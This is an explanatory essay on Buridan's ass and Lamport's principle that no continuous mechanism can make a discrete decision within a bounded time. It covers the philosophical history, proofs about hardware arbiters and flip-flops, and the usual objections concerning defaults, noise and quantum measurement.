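# Why agents with continuous decision rules must sometimes be indecisive

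## Buridan's ass and the two problems it names

Buridan's ass is a thought experiment about choice. A hungry donkey stands midway between two equal bales of hay, finds no reason to walk to one rather than the other, and starves. The story is named after Jean Buridan, a philosopher who taught in Paris in the fourteenth century, and for most of its history it has been part of the debate about free will.

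The computer scientist Leslie Lamport used the ass differently in *Buridan's Principle* (1984), arguing that it can starve even if it has an excellent way of breaking ties. Because its movements depend continuously on where it starts, it cannot be guaranteed to reach one of the bales by a fixed time. His general claim, which he named Buridan's principle, is that no mechanism can make a discrete decision within a bounded time if the input to that decision has a continuous range of values. Almost every decision may still end quickly, but no single time limit can cover them all.

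The name "Buridan's ass" covers two problems. The first is that the ass has no reason to prefer either bale, so if it acts only on reasons, it seems to have nothing to act on. The second is that the ass may run out of time. Even with a good rule for choosing, it may starve before it finishes applying the rule, because the bales lie too close to the point where the rule's answer changes. People easily confuse the two problems because both arise when the options are equal or nearly equal, and they often offer a solution to the first as if it also solved the second.

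### Where the story comes from

Aristotle's *On the Heavens* contains an earlier version about a man. Aristotle was attacking an idea he credits to Anaximander, that the earth rests at the centre because it has no more reason to move one way than another. By that reasoning, a man who is equally hungry and thirsty, and equally far from food and drink, must stay where he is. Aristotle adds the example of a hair that never breaks under any tension, provided the tension is even. He replies that fire at the centre would be just as evenly placed, but fire does not stay there. It moves outwards in pieces, each to its own part of the edge. Balance alone therefore doesn't imply rest, at least for something that can split up, unlike a donkey.

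Ernesto Perini-Santos, in *Un supplément d'âne*, identifies the argument that all these stories share and calls it the principle of justice. If two things, a and b, both have property F, and a has another property G because it is F, then, other things being equal, either both have G or neither does. Here F is "a bale of this size at this distance" and G is "the bale the ass walks to". The ass cannot walk to both, so it walks to neither. William of Ockham, an English philosopher a little older than Buridan, used this kind of reasoning to distinguish natural agents, such as fire, from free ones. A fire equally close to several pieces of fuel must heat all of them or none, while a free agent can choose one of two equal options by itself.

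The idea that a free will breaks the tie is older than Ockham. The Persian theologian Al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, imagined a man who wants two similar dates and can take only one. Al-Ghazali thought the man would surely take one, because he has a faculty for telling similar things apart. The Andalusian philosopher Averroes took the opposite view.

Buridan seems never to have told the story. Nicholas Rescher argued in *Choice Without Preference* (1960) that the attribution is a mistake, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Buridan*, the ass appears nowhere in his writings. Perini-Santos shows that Buridan did discuss a traveller with two roads from Paris to Avignon. The traveller's will can take either road without anything else determining the choice, or it can wait until reason has found out which road is better.

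This contradicts a common account of Buridan, which says he thought a rational choice between equals was impossible. He raised the argument for that view in order to reject it. He said that those who reason from fire and stones to the human will might as well argue that humans cannot laugh because no other animal does. He was less confident about animals. In his example, a hungry dog sees both food and its master with a stick, and the stronger judgement determines what the dog does. He does not say what happens when the two judgements are equally strong, which is the ass's situation. He also conceded that the difference between our will and a dog's appetite is something to accept more on faith than on natural reason.

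The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tentatively suggests that the ass began as a parody. Buridan held that the will can put off a choice while the goodness of an option remains uncertain, and later critics found it absurd that freedom might consist in doing nothing. An ass that puts off its choice until it dies would illustrate their objection, so the conjecture fits, though nobody has documented the origin. The example was in print by 1597, when a logic text mentioned "Buridan's ass" as something readers would recognise, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to John Buridan*. Some eighty years later, Spinoza finished the *Ethics*, in which he accepted that a man in perfect balance between food and drink would die.

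Later writers changed the example. *God's problem of multiple choice* (2005), a paper on how God could select among equally good options, mentions two ladies of the court in Pierre Bayle's version and two fresh dollar bills in Rescher's.

### Picking without a reason

The standard modern answer to the lack of a reason is that people don't need one. *Picking and Choosing*, an essay by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser in Social Research's *Rationality, Choice, and Morality* (1977), introduced the terms for this answer. It defines choosing as deciding on the basis of reasons, and picking as taking one of several options between which one is strictly indifferent. A shopper who takes a can of soup from a row of identical cans is picking, because she has a reason to take a can but no reason to take that particular one.

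Cases like this are common. In a passage on the website Information Philosopher, the philosopher Steven Cahn gives the examples of choosing which record to play and which letter to open first. He says life would come close to a standstill if people had to find a reason before making such choices.

This seems right, though incomplete. The ass has an overwhelming reason to eat, and that reason supports either bale equally well. The principle of justice goes wrong if it demands a further reason to choose one bale over the other. Bayle had come close to this point when he wrote that the ass could save itself only if it could prefer one thing while seeing nothing worthier in it. Leibniz instead thought that small perceptions below awareness always tilt the balance, so a real tie never occurs. Either answer is enough to solve the problem of the missing reason.

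### Why a tie-breaker does not supply the time

Suppose the bales weigh about ten kilograms each, and the ass's rule is to go to the heavier bale, or to the left one if they weigh the same. This rule gives exactly one answer for every pair of bales, but to apply it, the ass must determine whether the weights are equal. If the right bale is heavier by one gram, or even a tenth of a gram, the ass should go right. The tie-breaker applies only when the difference is exactly zero, so the ass still has to distinguish that case from very small differences.

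Changing the ass's decision rule can move the hard case without removing it. Suppose the ass treats bales within ten grams of each other as equal and goes left. It no longer has to detect tiny differences near zero, but it must tell whether the right bale is heavier by 9.99 grams or 10.01, because at ten grams its choice changes from left to right. If it tosses a coin in close cases instead, there are two such boundaries, one between going left and tossing and one between tossing and going right. Leibniz's hidden inclinations also move the hard case. An ass with a secret preference for the left bale worth fifty grams of hay can easily choose between equal bales, but has difficulty when the right bale is fifty grams heavier.

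Each of these asses has a reason to pick a bale and a way of picking one, and would be content with either, but it may not finish deciding in time. Lamport makes the same observation about a driver who resolves to stop at a railway crossing whenever he can't decide if it is safe to cross, since the driver still has to decide whether he can decide. People have proposed cleverer defaults, including ones that start when a timer runs out, and these need a separate argument.

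The problem of ties can also arise without the problem of limited time. An ass with unlimited time but no way of picking between equal options will stay stuck at an exact tie, because no amount of looking will reveal a difference that isn't there. But an exact tie is a single point, and the slightest nudge breaks it. Limited time affects a range of inputs around the point where the answer changes. That range may be extremely narrow, but it has some width, so an ass can land in it by accident.

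### A picture of the terms

One graph can show all five terms needed to state the problem exactly. The horizontal axis is the input, which is the share of all the hay that lies in the left bale, from 0 to 1. The vertical axis is the ass's position one hour after it sees the bales. A height of 0 means it has reached the right bale, 1 means it has reached the left bale, and anything between means it is still somewhere on the path. The points for all the shares form a curve.

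A function is continuous if you can draw its curve without lifting the pen from the paper. More exactly, a function f is continuous at an input x if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is some distance δ > 0 such that every input within δ of x gives an output within ε of f(x). A continuous decision rule has this property, so a small enough change in the hay makes only a small change in where the ass is at any given time.

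The input range is connected if it has no gaps, so that any input can be changed gradually into any other. Moving hay from one bale to the other a wisp at a time is close enough to this. Other inputs do have gaps. Lamport points out that a computer normally reads a stored bit as a voltage in one of two separate ranges, one for zero and one for one. Deciding between them is easy because no input falls in the gap.

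A decision is discrete if only separate outcomes are acceptable, which here are the top and bottom of the sheet. The deadline is the hour at which the drawing shows the ass, so a different deadline gives a different drawing. The decision boundary is the input at which the rule's preferred option changes. For an unbiased ass, that is a share of one half.

A continuous curve can be as steep as we like. Suppose it stays at height 0 up to a share of 0.49, then rises in a straight line to reach 1 at a share of 0.51, so that the height in between is 50 × (share − 0.49). With twenty kilograms of hay in all, the ass is caught between the bales only if the left one weighs between 9.8 and 10.2 kilograms. Making the climb a hundred times steeper shrinks that 400-gram range to 4 grams but doesn't eliminate it, and at a share of one half the ass is still halfway. Lamport's proof relies on the fact that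 a continuous curve that starts at 0 and ends at 1 must pass through every height in between.

### Late, in between, or near one half

What the ass does in that narrow stretch can take three forms, and all of them go by the name of indecision.

A decision may come late. Suppose a customer at an ice cream counter likes chocolate and vanilla about equally, and the shop closes while she is still choosing. If she eventually decides, she will clearly pick one flavor, but nothing guarantees that she will do so by any particular time.

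The agent may do something in between. A driver approaching a changing traffic light brakes, changes their mind, accelerates, and ends up in the middle of the junction on red. Either stopping or driving through would have been fine. In-between actions are harmful only where the decision really is discrete. Sometimes it isn't, as when Lamport advises a customer choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream to try half of each.

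A decision maker can sometimes exchange one of these problems for the other. Lamport describes a driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road. If the driver keeps his speed, he has to pick a side before he gets there, and on some approaches he will hit the tree. If he is willing to stop, he can make sure he never hits it, but there is no limit on how long he may sit in front of it deciding. Lamport judges that the driver is much less likely to get stuck for good than to crash at full speed, so being willing to stop is a good trade.

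The last form of indecision is a prompt, definite decision that is as random as a coin flip. For example, a tennis line judge might immediately call every ball "in" or "out". She almost always says "in" when a ball lands well inside the line, and almost never when it lands well outside. If her chance of saying "in" varies continuously with where the ball lands, then at some spot near the line it is one half. No single call looks indecisive, and the indecision would show only if a hundred balls landed on that spot and she called about fifty of them in.

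There are two ways to avoid this indecision. One is to use a rule that ignores the input. A man who always orders vanilla never hesitates, and his rule is continuous because its graph is a flat line. But he orders vanilla even on a day when the chocolate is superb. Lamport rejects the rules "always wait for the train" and "always pass to the right of the tree" as impractical. No driver will wait at a crossing for a train that is an hour away, or pass to the right of a tree that stands at the right-hand edge of the road.

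The other way is to use a rule that jumps. A postal tariff charges one price for letters up to 100 grams and a higher price above that, with no price in between. Such a rule is mathematically possible, but somebody has to weigh the letter, and the scale's pointer moves continuously. Lamport's argument about the ass assumes that every physical mechanism is continuous like the pointer, so none can carry out a jump exactly.

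## The proof that no continuous decision maker always meets a deadline

Buridan's principle rests on five premises. If a decision maker satisfies all of them, there are inputs for which it misses its deadline.

1. Continuity: at any given time, the decision maker's state depends continuously on its input.
2. Connected inputs: the range of possible inputs has no gaps.
3. Separate outcomes: the decision is discrete, so a position between the bales doesn't count.
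4. A fixed deadline: one time limit applies to every input.
5. At least two real outcomes: some inputs lead to one decision by the deadline, and some lead to another.

None of the five premises specifies how the ass decides, so the conclusion holds whether it weighs the hay, sniffs it or follows a habit. A cleverer method can avoid the conclusion only by violating one of the premises.

### An ass that starts somewhere on a line

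In Lamport's version, the bales are equal and the ass's starting position varies. The bales are at positions 0 and 1, and the ass starts at some x from 0 to 1. Lamport writes A_t(x) for its position at time t. He assumes for simplicity that an ass that reaches a bale stays there, so A_t(0) = 0 and A_t(1) = 1 at every time t.

For any deadline t, the ass's position at time t varies continuously from 0 to 1 as its starting position increases from 0 to 1. Some starting position x* therefore has A_t(x*) = 1/2, so an ass that starts there is halfway between the bales at the deadline.

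Continuity extends the failure at x* to nearby starting positions. This matters because an ass placed at random has no real chance of starting exactly at x*. Continuity at x*, with a tolerance of 1/4, gives a distance δ > 0 such that every start within δ of x* leaves the ass between 1/4 and 3/4 at the deadline. The ass therefore fails to reach a bale in time from any start in an interval 2δ wide. The argument works for any deadline t, even one long enough for the ass to starve.

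### How wide the failing interval is

The argument gives no value for δ. Finding one requires a model of how the ass moves, and a very simple model will do. Put the bales 1 metre apart and let y be the ass's offset from the midpoint, so that the bales are at y = −0.5 and y = 0.5. Suppose the ass walks away from the midpoint at a speed proportional to its offset:

dy/dt = y/τ

Here τ is the time constant, which we can set at 1 second. An ass that is 10 centimetres off centre walks at 10 centimetres per second, and one exactly at the centre doesn't move at all, like a pencil balanced on its point. From a starting offset d, the offset after t seconds is d × e^(t/τ). It reaches half a metre after

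τ × ln(0.5/d)

seconds. That is about 6.2 seconds from a millimetre off centre and 13.1 seconds from a micrometre. Making the offset a thousand times smaller always adds the same 6.9 seconds. The decision time therefore has no upper limit, but it grows very slowly as the ass starts closer to the centre.

With a deadline of 60 seconds, the ass fails if its offset is less than 0.5 × e^(−60) metres. Counting both sides of the centre, the failing interval is about 9 × 10^−27 metres wide, roughly 200 billion times narrower than a proton. If someone sets the ass down at random between the bales, its chance of missing a deadline of t seconds is e^(−t/τ), and its average decision time is one second. Lamport gives this sort of rarity as the only reason we don't find many asses starved by indecision.

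For this ass, the curve of A_t(x) is flat at both ends, with a straight ramp of slope e^(t/τ) through the midpoint. After 3.9 seconds the slope is 50, the same as that of the ramp in the picture of the hay shares. After a minute it is about 10^26, which would look like a vertical jump on any graph.

The proof establishes that failures exist, but how rare they are depends on the dynamics, and heavily on the time constant τ. An ass with a time constant of 10 seconds misses the same 60-second deadline if it starts within an interval 2.5 millimetres wide, which is about one start in 400. Whether Buridan's principle matters for a particular decision therefore depends on how the time constant compares with the time available, and the proof doesn't provide either number.

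An interval of 10^−26 metres is also far too small to measure, and nobody can watch an arbiter for an infinite time. Lamport compares Buridan's principle with Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses. No measurement of finite precision can show that an orbit is exactly an ellipse, but the law correctly predicts that measurements will fit one closely. Buridan's principle similarly predicts that a decision will occasionally take far longer than usual.

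Psychologists may already have data on this. Lamport found a survey of reaction-time research that described two models of how long people take to choose between two answers. In both models, the time goes to infinity as the stimulus approaches the point where the correct answer changes. But the curves psychologists plotted from their experiments stayed finite there, and the survey did not address the discrepancy.

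### Decisions as histories

Lamport's argument about the ass concerns the animal's position at one moment. An electronic device usually turns one time-varying signal into another, so it is less obvious what continuity means for it. *On the Glitch Phenomenon* (Lamport and Palais, 2017), written by 1976, gives a definition that covers this case.

A flip-flop is a circuit with two stable states that stores one bit. Engineers tended to believe that continuity didn't apply to it because it always settles into one state or the other. Lamport and Palais wrote their paper to answer this doubt, but *IEEE Transactions on Computers* rejected it in November 1976. According to Lamport, the engineers who reviewed it couldn't follow the mathematics.

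The paper treats a device as a map Δ from input histories to output histories. An input history i gives the value of the input at every moment, and Δ(i) is the resulting output history. The paper defines closeness between histories using the compact-open topology, in which a sequence of histories converges to a history f if, for every r, the largest difference from f between times −r and r shrinks to zero. Roughly, two histories are close if they are nearly equal over a long interval around time 0, even if they differ greatly outside it.

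With this definition, the flip-flop's behaviour can be continuous even though its final states are separate. If two of the one-second asses start a micrometre from the centre, one to the left and the other to the right, they end up at opposite bales, a metre apart. But after 6 seconds they are still less than a millimetre apart, and they would stay close for longer if they started closer together. The whole history therefore changes continuously with the starting position, even though the final position jumps as the start crosses the centre.

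Lamport and Palais use an arbiter as their example. One pulse arrives on wire a and one on wire b, each at some moment between time 0 and time 1. The arbiter must put out a positive pulse if a's pulse came first and the same pulse upside down if b's came first. If the two arrive too close together to tell apart, either output will do, but nothing else is acceptable. The proof then has three steps:

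1. The map Δ is continuous.
2. The set of input histories is connected by paths. To get from one pair of arrival times to another, slide both times steadily from the old values to the new.
3. The set of outputs in which the decision comes before a fixed time r is not connected by paths. A positive pulse can slide earlier or later, up to time r, but it can't turn into a negative pulse without passing through outputs that are neither.

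A continuous map turns a path of inputs into a path of outputs. As the arrival times shift continuously from a's pulse being clearly first to b's being clearly first, the output follows a path from a positive pulse to a negative one. The third step of the proof implies that this path must leave the set of outputs decided by time r. So for some pair of arrival times, the arbiter has not decided by time r.

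The third step fails if there is no deadline and the arbiter may never decide. Suppose a positive pulse starts at time 1, the next at time 2, a later one at time 50, and so on without bound. Anyone who watches for a fixed period will see only a flat line if the pulse starts after they stop watching. In the compact-open topology, these pulses therefore converge to the flat line at zero, and so do negative pulses with the same start times.

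This gives a path from the positive pulse to the negative one. Let s run from 0 to 1. While s is below 1/2, the output is a positive pulse starting at time 1/(1 − 2s), which is 1 when s = 0, 2 when s = 1/4 and 50 when s = 0.49. At s = 1/2, the output is the flat line. When s is above 1/2, the output is a negative pulse starting at time 1/(2s − 1), which falls to 1 as s reaches 1. Every output on the path is a proper pulse except the flat line, where the arbiter never decides. A continuous arbiter that never produces half-pulses must have the flat line among its possible outputs.

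*Newtonian Arbiters Cannot be Proven Correct* (Mendler and Stroup, 1993) shows that even an arbiter with unlimited time can't be certain to decide eventually, unless it sometimes gives both answers. The arbiter in the paper controls a shared connection that two processors request. Each pair of request times is a point in a square, coloured red if the arbiter eventually grants the connection to processor 1 and blue if it eventually grants it to processor 2. A small change in the timing makes only a small change in the output voltage at any moment, so the points close to a red point are also red, and likewise for blue.

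If the arbiter always grants at least one request, every point in the square has a colour. But a square is all in one piece, so two regions of this kind can't cover it without overlapping. So at some points the arbiter grants both requests. Since it may not withdraw a grant while the request lasts, both processors then have the connection at once. An arbiter that prevents this has to leave some points uncoloured, so for some timings it never decides.

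The set of such timings can be extremely small. *Proving Newtonian Arbiters Correct, almost surely* (Mitchell, 1996) analyses a simple model arbiter and proves that it eventually grants a request with probability 1. The states from which it never grants one form a set of lower dimension than the whole state space, so they have zero volume, just as a line has zero area. For the one-second ass, the only such state is the midpoint. Removing the deadline reduces the starting points at which the ass fails from an interval to a single point, and the probability of failure from tiny to zero.

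### Branicky's proof and the logarithmic law

The first step of the Lamport–Palais proof, that Δ is continuous, depends on the physics of the device. Lamport and Palais could rely on standard theorems for devices that obey ordinary differential equations, with or without delays. They knew of no general result for partial differential equations, which describe quantities that vary across space as well as time.

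Researchers had already applied differential equations to the problem. Hurtado and Elliott (1975), in *Ambiguous Behavior of Logic Bistable Systems*, showed that some inputs can drive a two-state device into an undefined region and leave it there for an unbounded time. Branicky (1993), in *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter*, added a bound on how fast a device can decide, in terms of its gain. He wrote the proof in response to a challenge John Wyatt set in a course at MIT.

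Branicky's arbiter has two buttons and must report which was pressed first. If the presses are at least T_a seconds apart, the report must be correct. If they are closer together, either report is acceptable. In both cases, the arbiter must decide within T_d seconds. Branicky proves that no device of finite size and finite gain can meet this specification, however large T_a and T_d are, if it gives the same result whenever the experiment is repeated.

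Finite gain means that the device's equations are Lipschitz. Its internal state changes at a rate that depends on the state and on which buttons are down. For the same buttons, the rates at two different states differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the states. So if two copies of the device have the same buttons down and their states start a small distance apart, then t seconds later the states are at most e^(Lt) times as far apart.

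The proof starts with the gap between the presses. Change it in tiny steps, each shorter than δ seconds, from "button 0 first by T_a" to "button 1 first by T_a". The report changes somewhere along the way, so there are two neighbouring gaps, less than δ apart, that produce opposite reports. Now compare those two runs of the device:

- They begin in the same state, and their inputs differ only for a moment of length less than δ. In that moment their states can drift apart by at most a fixed multiple of δ.
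- After that they obey the same equation, so by the time limit they are at most C × δ × e^(L × T_d) apart, where C doesn't depend on δ.
- The output also has finite gain, so two states that produce opposite reports must be at least some fixed distance D apart.

So D is at most C × δ × e^(L × T_d). But for any value of T_d, we can choose δ small enough to make this false, which is a contradiction.

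Rearranging the inequality shows how much time the device needs:

T_d ≥ (1/L) × ln(D/(C × δ))

Under the logarithmic law of decision time, the time that even the best arbiter needs to decide between signals arriving ε seconds apart grows in proportion to ln(1/ε). Strictly, ε should measure the distance from the decision boundary, which lies at a perfect tie only if the arbiter is fair. A bias towards one button moves the boundary, just as a preference for one bale does.

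Branicky then describes an idealised device that takes a time of this order to decide, so the bound can't be improved much. Its state is a single number x that starts at zero. While only button 0 is down, x rises at 1 unit per second, and while only button 1 is down, it falls at the same rate. Once both are down, x follows dx/dt = Lx, which is the equation of the ass with τ = 1/L. The device reports button 0 when x reaches 1 and button 1 when x reaches −1.

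If button 0 leads by ε seconds, x equals ε at the moment of the second press. It then grows exponentially and reaches 1 after a further (1/L) × ln(1/ε) seconds. With L = 1 per second, a lead of a microsecond takes 13.8 seconds to resolve, and a lead of a nanosecond takes 20.7 seconds. After an exact tie, x stays at zero forever. Branicky points out that the device has to start at exactly zero, which noise would prevent in any real device.

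Lamport's argument requires finite gain. Suppose the ass walks away from the centre at a speed equal to the square root of its offset (in metres and seconds) instead of the offset itself. The square root is continuous, but its graph is vertical at zero, so the gain there is infinite. The ass now reaches a bale in less than 1.5 seconds from any offset other than zero. If it starts at exactly zero, the equation has many solutions, so the ass may wait for any length of time and then set off in either direction. Its later position is therefore no longer a function of where it started, and the first step of Lamport's argument fails. In *The Dome*, Norton (2006) describes a similar case, a dome shaped so that Newton's equations allow a mass at rest on the apex to start sliding spontaneously.

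A model can also break the continuity premise by including a switch that acts instantly. In *Universal Computation and Other Capabilities of Hybrid and Continuous Dynamical Systems*, Branicky (1995) found that hybrid systems, which combine differential equations with instantaneous changes of mode, can implement a perfect arbiter. In one design, an internal variable rises while only button 1 is down. If it reaches a whole number before somebody presses button 2, a stored bit flips and the device moves toward one answer; otherwise, it moves toward the other. There is no intermediate case because the bit flips instantly.

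For this reason Branicky criticised writers who inferred that an arbiter is impossible directly from the fact that its input is continuous and its output is not. One must also prove that the map from input to output is continuous, and a model with a hidden discontinuity will give the wrong answer. *Unfaithful Glitch Propagation in Existing Binary Circuit Models* reports that the standard models of digital circuits had this problem. These models imply that a circuit can filter out short pulses within a bounded time, which no real circuit can do.

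Ferdowsi, Függer and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful dynamic timing analysis of digital circuits using continuous thresholded mode-switched ODEs*, have since proved continuity for a large class of circuit models. In these models, digital inputs select which equation governs a voltage, and the digital output depends on whether the voltage is above a threshold. If the equations share a Lipschitz constant K and no voltage changes faster than M, then two input signals that differ for a total of d seconds lead to voltages that are at most 2M × e^(KT) × d apart at time T. The exponential factor is the same as in Branicky's argument. Under mild conditions, circuits built from these components are also continuous, so combining many continuous gates can't produce a jump.

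### The crossing, the tree and the balloon

Lamport applied the continuity argument to several situations on the road and in the air. In each, the result depends on the shape of the set of safe positions.

At an unguarded railway crossing, a driver stops at a sign and then crosses when it is safe. Let the train reach the crossing at time 0, and let x be the time at which the car reaches the sign. If the car arrives long before the train, it is on the far side of the track by time 0. If it arrives after time 0, it is still on the near side when the train comes. Because the car's position at time 0 varies continuously with x, some arrival time in between puts the car in the middle of the track at time 0. The track has width, so a range of arrival times puts the car on it at time 0.

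Resolving to stay at the sign when in doubt doesn't remove this range. Some drivers still fall between those who cross with time to spare and those who never move, and they set off too late or hesitate halfway. Lamport argues that a crossing gate makes such cases rarer but doesn't rule them out, since a gate coming down on a hesitating car could slow it just enough to leave it in front of the train. He knew of no investigation that had considered this as a cause of accidents, and wrote that it might happen "once in an eon or once a year".

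The same kind of argument shows why the driver heading for a tree can avoid a crash if he is willing to stop. Suppose he is travelling north, and let x be his east–west position as he crosses some line well before the tree. He can slow down more the closer his path would take him to the tree. The car's positions at a fixed time, for all values of x, then form a continuous curve that starts on the road west of the tree, passes south of the tree, and comes back up on the east, so it need not go through the trunk.

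Stopping thus adds a safe position between passing the tree on the left and passing it on the right. The crossing has no such position, because its safe positions lie on a line that the track cuts in two, while those around a tree form a single connected area. Two people walking towards each other in a corridor are in the same situation as the driver and the tree, since relative to one person, the other moves like the car. Both can avoid a collision but may take arbitrarily long to get past each other.

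Lamport proves that an aircraft that can't stop will hit a stationary balloon from some starting positions, even though Buridan's principle doesn't apply. The principle covers discrete decisions, and this decision isn't discrete because the pilot can climb or dive as well as turn, so the safe ways past form a continuous ring around the balloon.

The aircraft flies north from a starting point in a vertical plane P, and a second vertical plane Q passes through the balloon. Lamport assumes that the aircraft always crosses Q, and that if it starts far enough east of, west of, above or below the balloon, it passes the balloon on that side. A continuous function F maps each starting point in P to the point where the aircraft crosses Q.

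If the start moves once around a large rectangle in P, with each side far enough out for the assumption to hold, the crossing point passes east of the balloon, above it, west of it and below it, so it traces a closed loop around the balloon. As the rectangle shrinks gradually to a single point, its loop in Q must also shrink continuously to a point. Just as a loop of string around a post can't shrink to a point without passing through the post, this loop must touch the balloon at some stage, and the corresponding start leads to a collision. Because the balloon has some size, the starts that lead to collisions fill a region of P. The full proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

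The pilot's problem arises because the starting points vary in two dimensions. If the aircraft always started on one horizontal line, the pilot could pass over the balloon whenever the approach was close, and the crossing points would form an arch above it. When the starts also vary in height, the pilot cannot always pass over, since an aircraft that starts far below the balloon must pass below it. An aircraft that can hover avoids the problem, like the car that can brake, because it need not cross Q.

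As with the ass, how much this matters depends on the dynamics. Suppose the balloon has a radius of 10 metres, and the pilot steers so that the aircraft's distance from the line through the balloon's centre doubles every second. With ten seconds' warning, that distance grows about a thousandfold, so the aircraft will hit the balloon only if it starts within about a centimetre of the line. The starting positions that lead to a collision form a disc, and another second of warning divides its area by four. If the ass's offset also doubled every second, an extra second would only halve the interval of starting positions from which it fails.

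## Objections to the proof, premise by premise

Lamport reports that people hearing of Buridan's principle for the first time usually find it unbelievable and start proposing ways around it. Because the conclusion follows from the five premises, a proposal can succeed only by making one of them false. Some of the best-known proposals leave all five true, while others make one false only in an idealised model or in one part of a device.

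### "Use a default when undecided"

One objection to the premise that the outcomes are separate is that the ass could go left whenever it can't decide. This adds an outcome, "left by default", which is meant to fill the gap between the two bales. But going left by default is still separate from going right, and the ass needs some way to tell which applies. A fixed tolerance for close weights only moves the hard case to the edge of the tolerance.

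A timer runs at the same speed whatever the hay weighs, but a rule based on one still requires very different actions from asses that start in almost the same place. Suppose there is a bale half a metre to each side of the midpoint, the ass's offset from the midpoint grows by a factor of e every second, and an ass that has not reached a bale after five seconds must go to the left one. In five seconds the offset grows about 148-fold. An ass that starts 3.37 millimetres to the right of the midpoint is then just arriving at the right-hand bale, while one that starts 3.30 millimetres to the right is still a centimetre short. The first should stay and eat, and the second should turn round and walk almost a metre to the left-hand bale.

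Something has to tell these two asses apart using a position that varies continuously. The hard case has moved from the midpoint to a point about 3.37 millimetres to its right. The ass, the timer and whatever checks the ass's position form one larger mechanism, and all five premises apply to it as they did to the ass alone.

The same reasoning defeats devices meant to detect indecision. Some engineers proposed adding a "metastability detector" to an arbiter, a circuit that would detect when the arbiter was stuck and step in. Branicky extended his proof to an arbiter with a third permitted output, which could mean "I don't know", "flip a coin" or "invoke metastability detector". The third output doesn't help, because as the gap between the button presses changes gradually, the output must still pass through forbidden values to get from one permitted value to another. Another suggestion was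 to have the circuit report each of its transitions back to the sender. Branicky answered that one could trivially build an arbiter from any device that reliably reported transitions.

People also make this mistake outside engineering. *Not Every Vote Counts*, an opinion piece in the New York Times in December 2008, proposed settling very close elections by coin toss to avoid lawsuits. Lamport wrote to the newspaper to explain the flaw. If a coin decides every election with a margin below 100 votes, the lawyers will argue over whether the margin was 99 or 100. This isn't exactly a case of Buridan's principle, as Lamport notes, because votes come in whole numbers, but the coin-toss default fails in the same way.

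A default can't guarantee a decision by the deadline, but it can still be worth having. Hesitation may do less harm at the new boundary than at the old one, or inputs may fall near the new boundary less often.

### "Noise will tip it"

One objection to the continuity premise is that real asses are subject to tiny vibrations. Such vibrations prevent anyone from balancing a ball on a knife edge, and it seems that they would also keep any ass from staying stuck between the bales. If random jolts move the ass, its position no longer depends only on where it started.

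Lamport replies that noise prevents people from starving the ass deliberately, but the ass can still starve by accident. If someone puts the ball down at a random position, a vibration is as likely to keep it from falling as to make it fall. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle likewise rules out only deliberate balancing, he says, because it forbids fixing the ball's position and momentum exactly. Lamport and Palais treat noise as another input, though an unpredictable one. For any given history of jolts, the ass's position still depends continuously on where it starts, so each history has its own interval of starting positions from which the ass starves.

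The simple model shows what noise does and doesn't change. With random jolts added, an ass that starts at offset d has, after t seconds, an offset of

e^(t/τ) × (d + N)

where N is the accumulated effect of the jolts, with the early ones counting most. In effect, noise moves the starting point from d to d + N. The ass misses the deadline if d + N falls in the same tiny interval around zero as before, and noise doesn't make that interval any narrower.

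Suppose noise alone would move the ass about a micrometre in a second, and τ is one second. Without noise, an ass placed exactly at the midpoint stays there forever. With noise, its chance of still being between the bales after a minute is about 5 × 10^−21, so it almost certainly reaches one. An ass placed at random has about a 9 × 10^−27 chance of still being between the bales after a minute, with or without noise.

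*Tails of exit times from unstable equilibria on the line* (Bakhtin and Pajor-Gyulai, 2018) shows how long a system with noise of size ε takes to leave a balance point. For any α above 1, the chance of taking more than α times the typical time shrinks in proportion to ε^(α − 1). The typical time is about τ × ln(1/ε), which is 13.8 seconds for the ass with micrometre noise. Its chance of needing more than twice that is roughly one in two million. An ass still stuck by then will need about one more second on average, however long it has already waited. So even with noise, the decision has no maximum time.

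Noise changes the kind of indecision. An ass at the midpoint, which would be late without noise, usually leaves within seconds and goes to each bale with probability one half. This is an improvement if either bale will do.

### "A flip-flop has only two final states"

Engineers doubted that continuity applied to a flip-flop because it always ends up storing a 0 or a 1. Lamport and Palais answered that only the final state jumps, while the continuity premise concerns the state at each finite time. Both can be true because a sequence of continuous functions can approach a function that jumps.

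The functions x, x², x³ and so on, for x from 0 to 1, are a familiar example. Each is continuous, but as the exponent grows they approach a function that is 0 everywhere below 1 and jumps to 1 at x = 1. At x = 0.99, the tenth power is about 0.90 and the thousandth is about 0.00004, while at x = 1 every power is 1.

Similarly, the curve of a flip-flop's state against its input gets steeper over time but becomes a jump only in the limit of infinite time. At any finite deadline the curve is still continuous, so the objection is correct about the final states but doesn't affect the proof.

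### "Quantum measurement is discrete"

Quantum mechanics poses a harder problem for the continuity premise. Measuring an electron's spin along a vertical axis always gives either up or down. An arbiter that measured a spin might therefore get a definite answer every time.

Lamport designed such an arbiter in order to find out what would go wrong. Its job is to read a flag that a computer may be in the middle of changing. It is based on the Stern–Gerlach apparatus, which uses a magnet to sort particles by spin, and it works as follows:

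1. The flag controls the direction of a first magnet. An electron passes through this magnet, which sets its spin.
2. A second device accelerates the electron to the right.
3. A fixed magnet deflects the electron upwards or downwards, depending on its spin, into one of two detectors.

If the flag is steady, the electron gets the correct spin and hits the correct detector. If the flag is changing, nobody can predict the spin, but either reading is acceptable. Since the measured spin must be up or down, the electron should reach one of the detectors within a fixed time.

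The difficulty lies in the electron's sideways motion. To get an answer within a fixed time, the operator has to insert the electron within a limited region of space. A quantum wave confined to such a region includes arbitrarily large momenta, so the electron has some chance of travelling so fast that the last magnet hardly deflects it and it flies between the detectors. A real Stern–Gerlach apparatus produces a continuous spread of electrons with two peaks, not two separate spots, and some electrons land in every region between the peaks. Anyone reading the result must then decide whether an electron in the middle went up or down.

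Lamport concluded that Buridan's principle implies a general law of measurement. For any three values x < y < z, if a measurement that finishes within a bounded time has some chance of giving a result near x and some chance of giving one near z, it must also have some chance of giving one near y. A measurement that broke this law could be used to build a perfect arbiter, which would report whether the result was above or below y.

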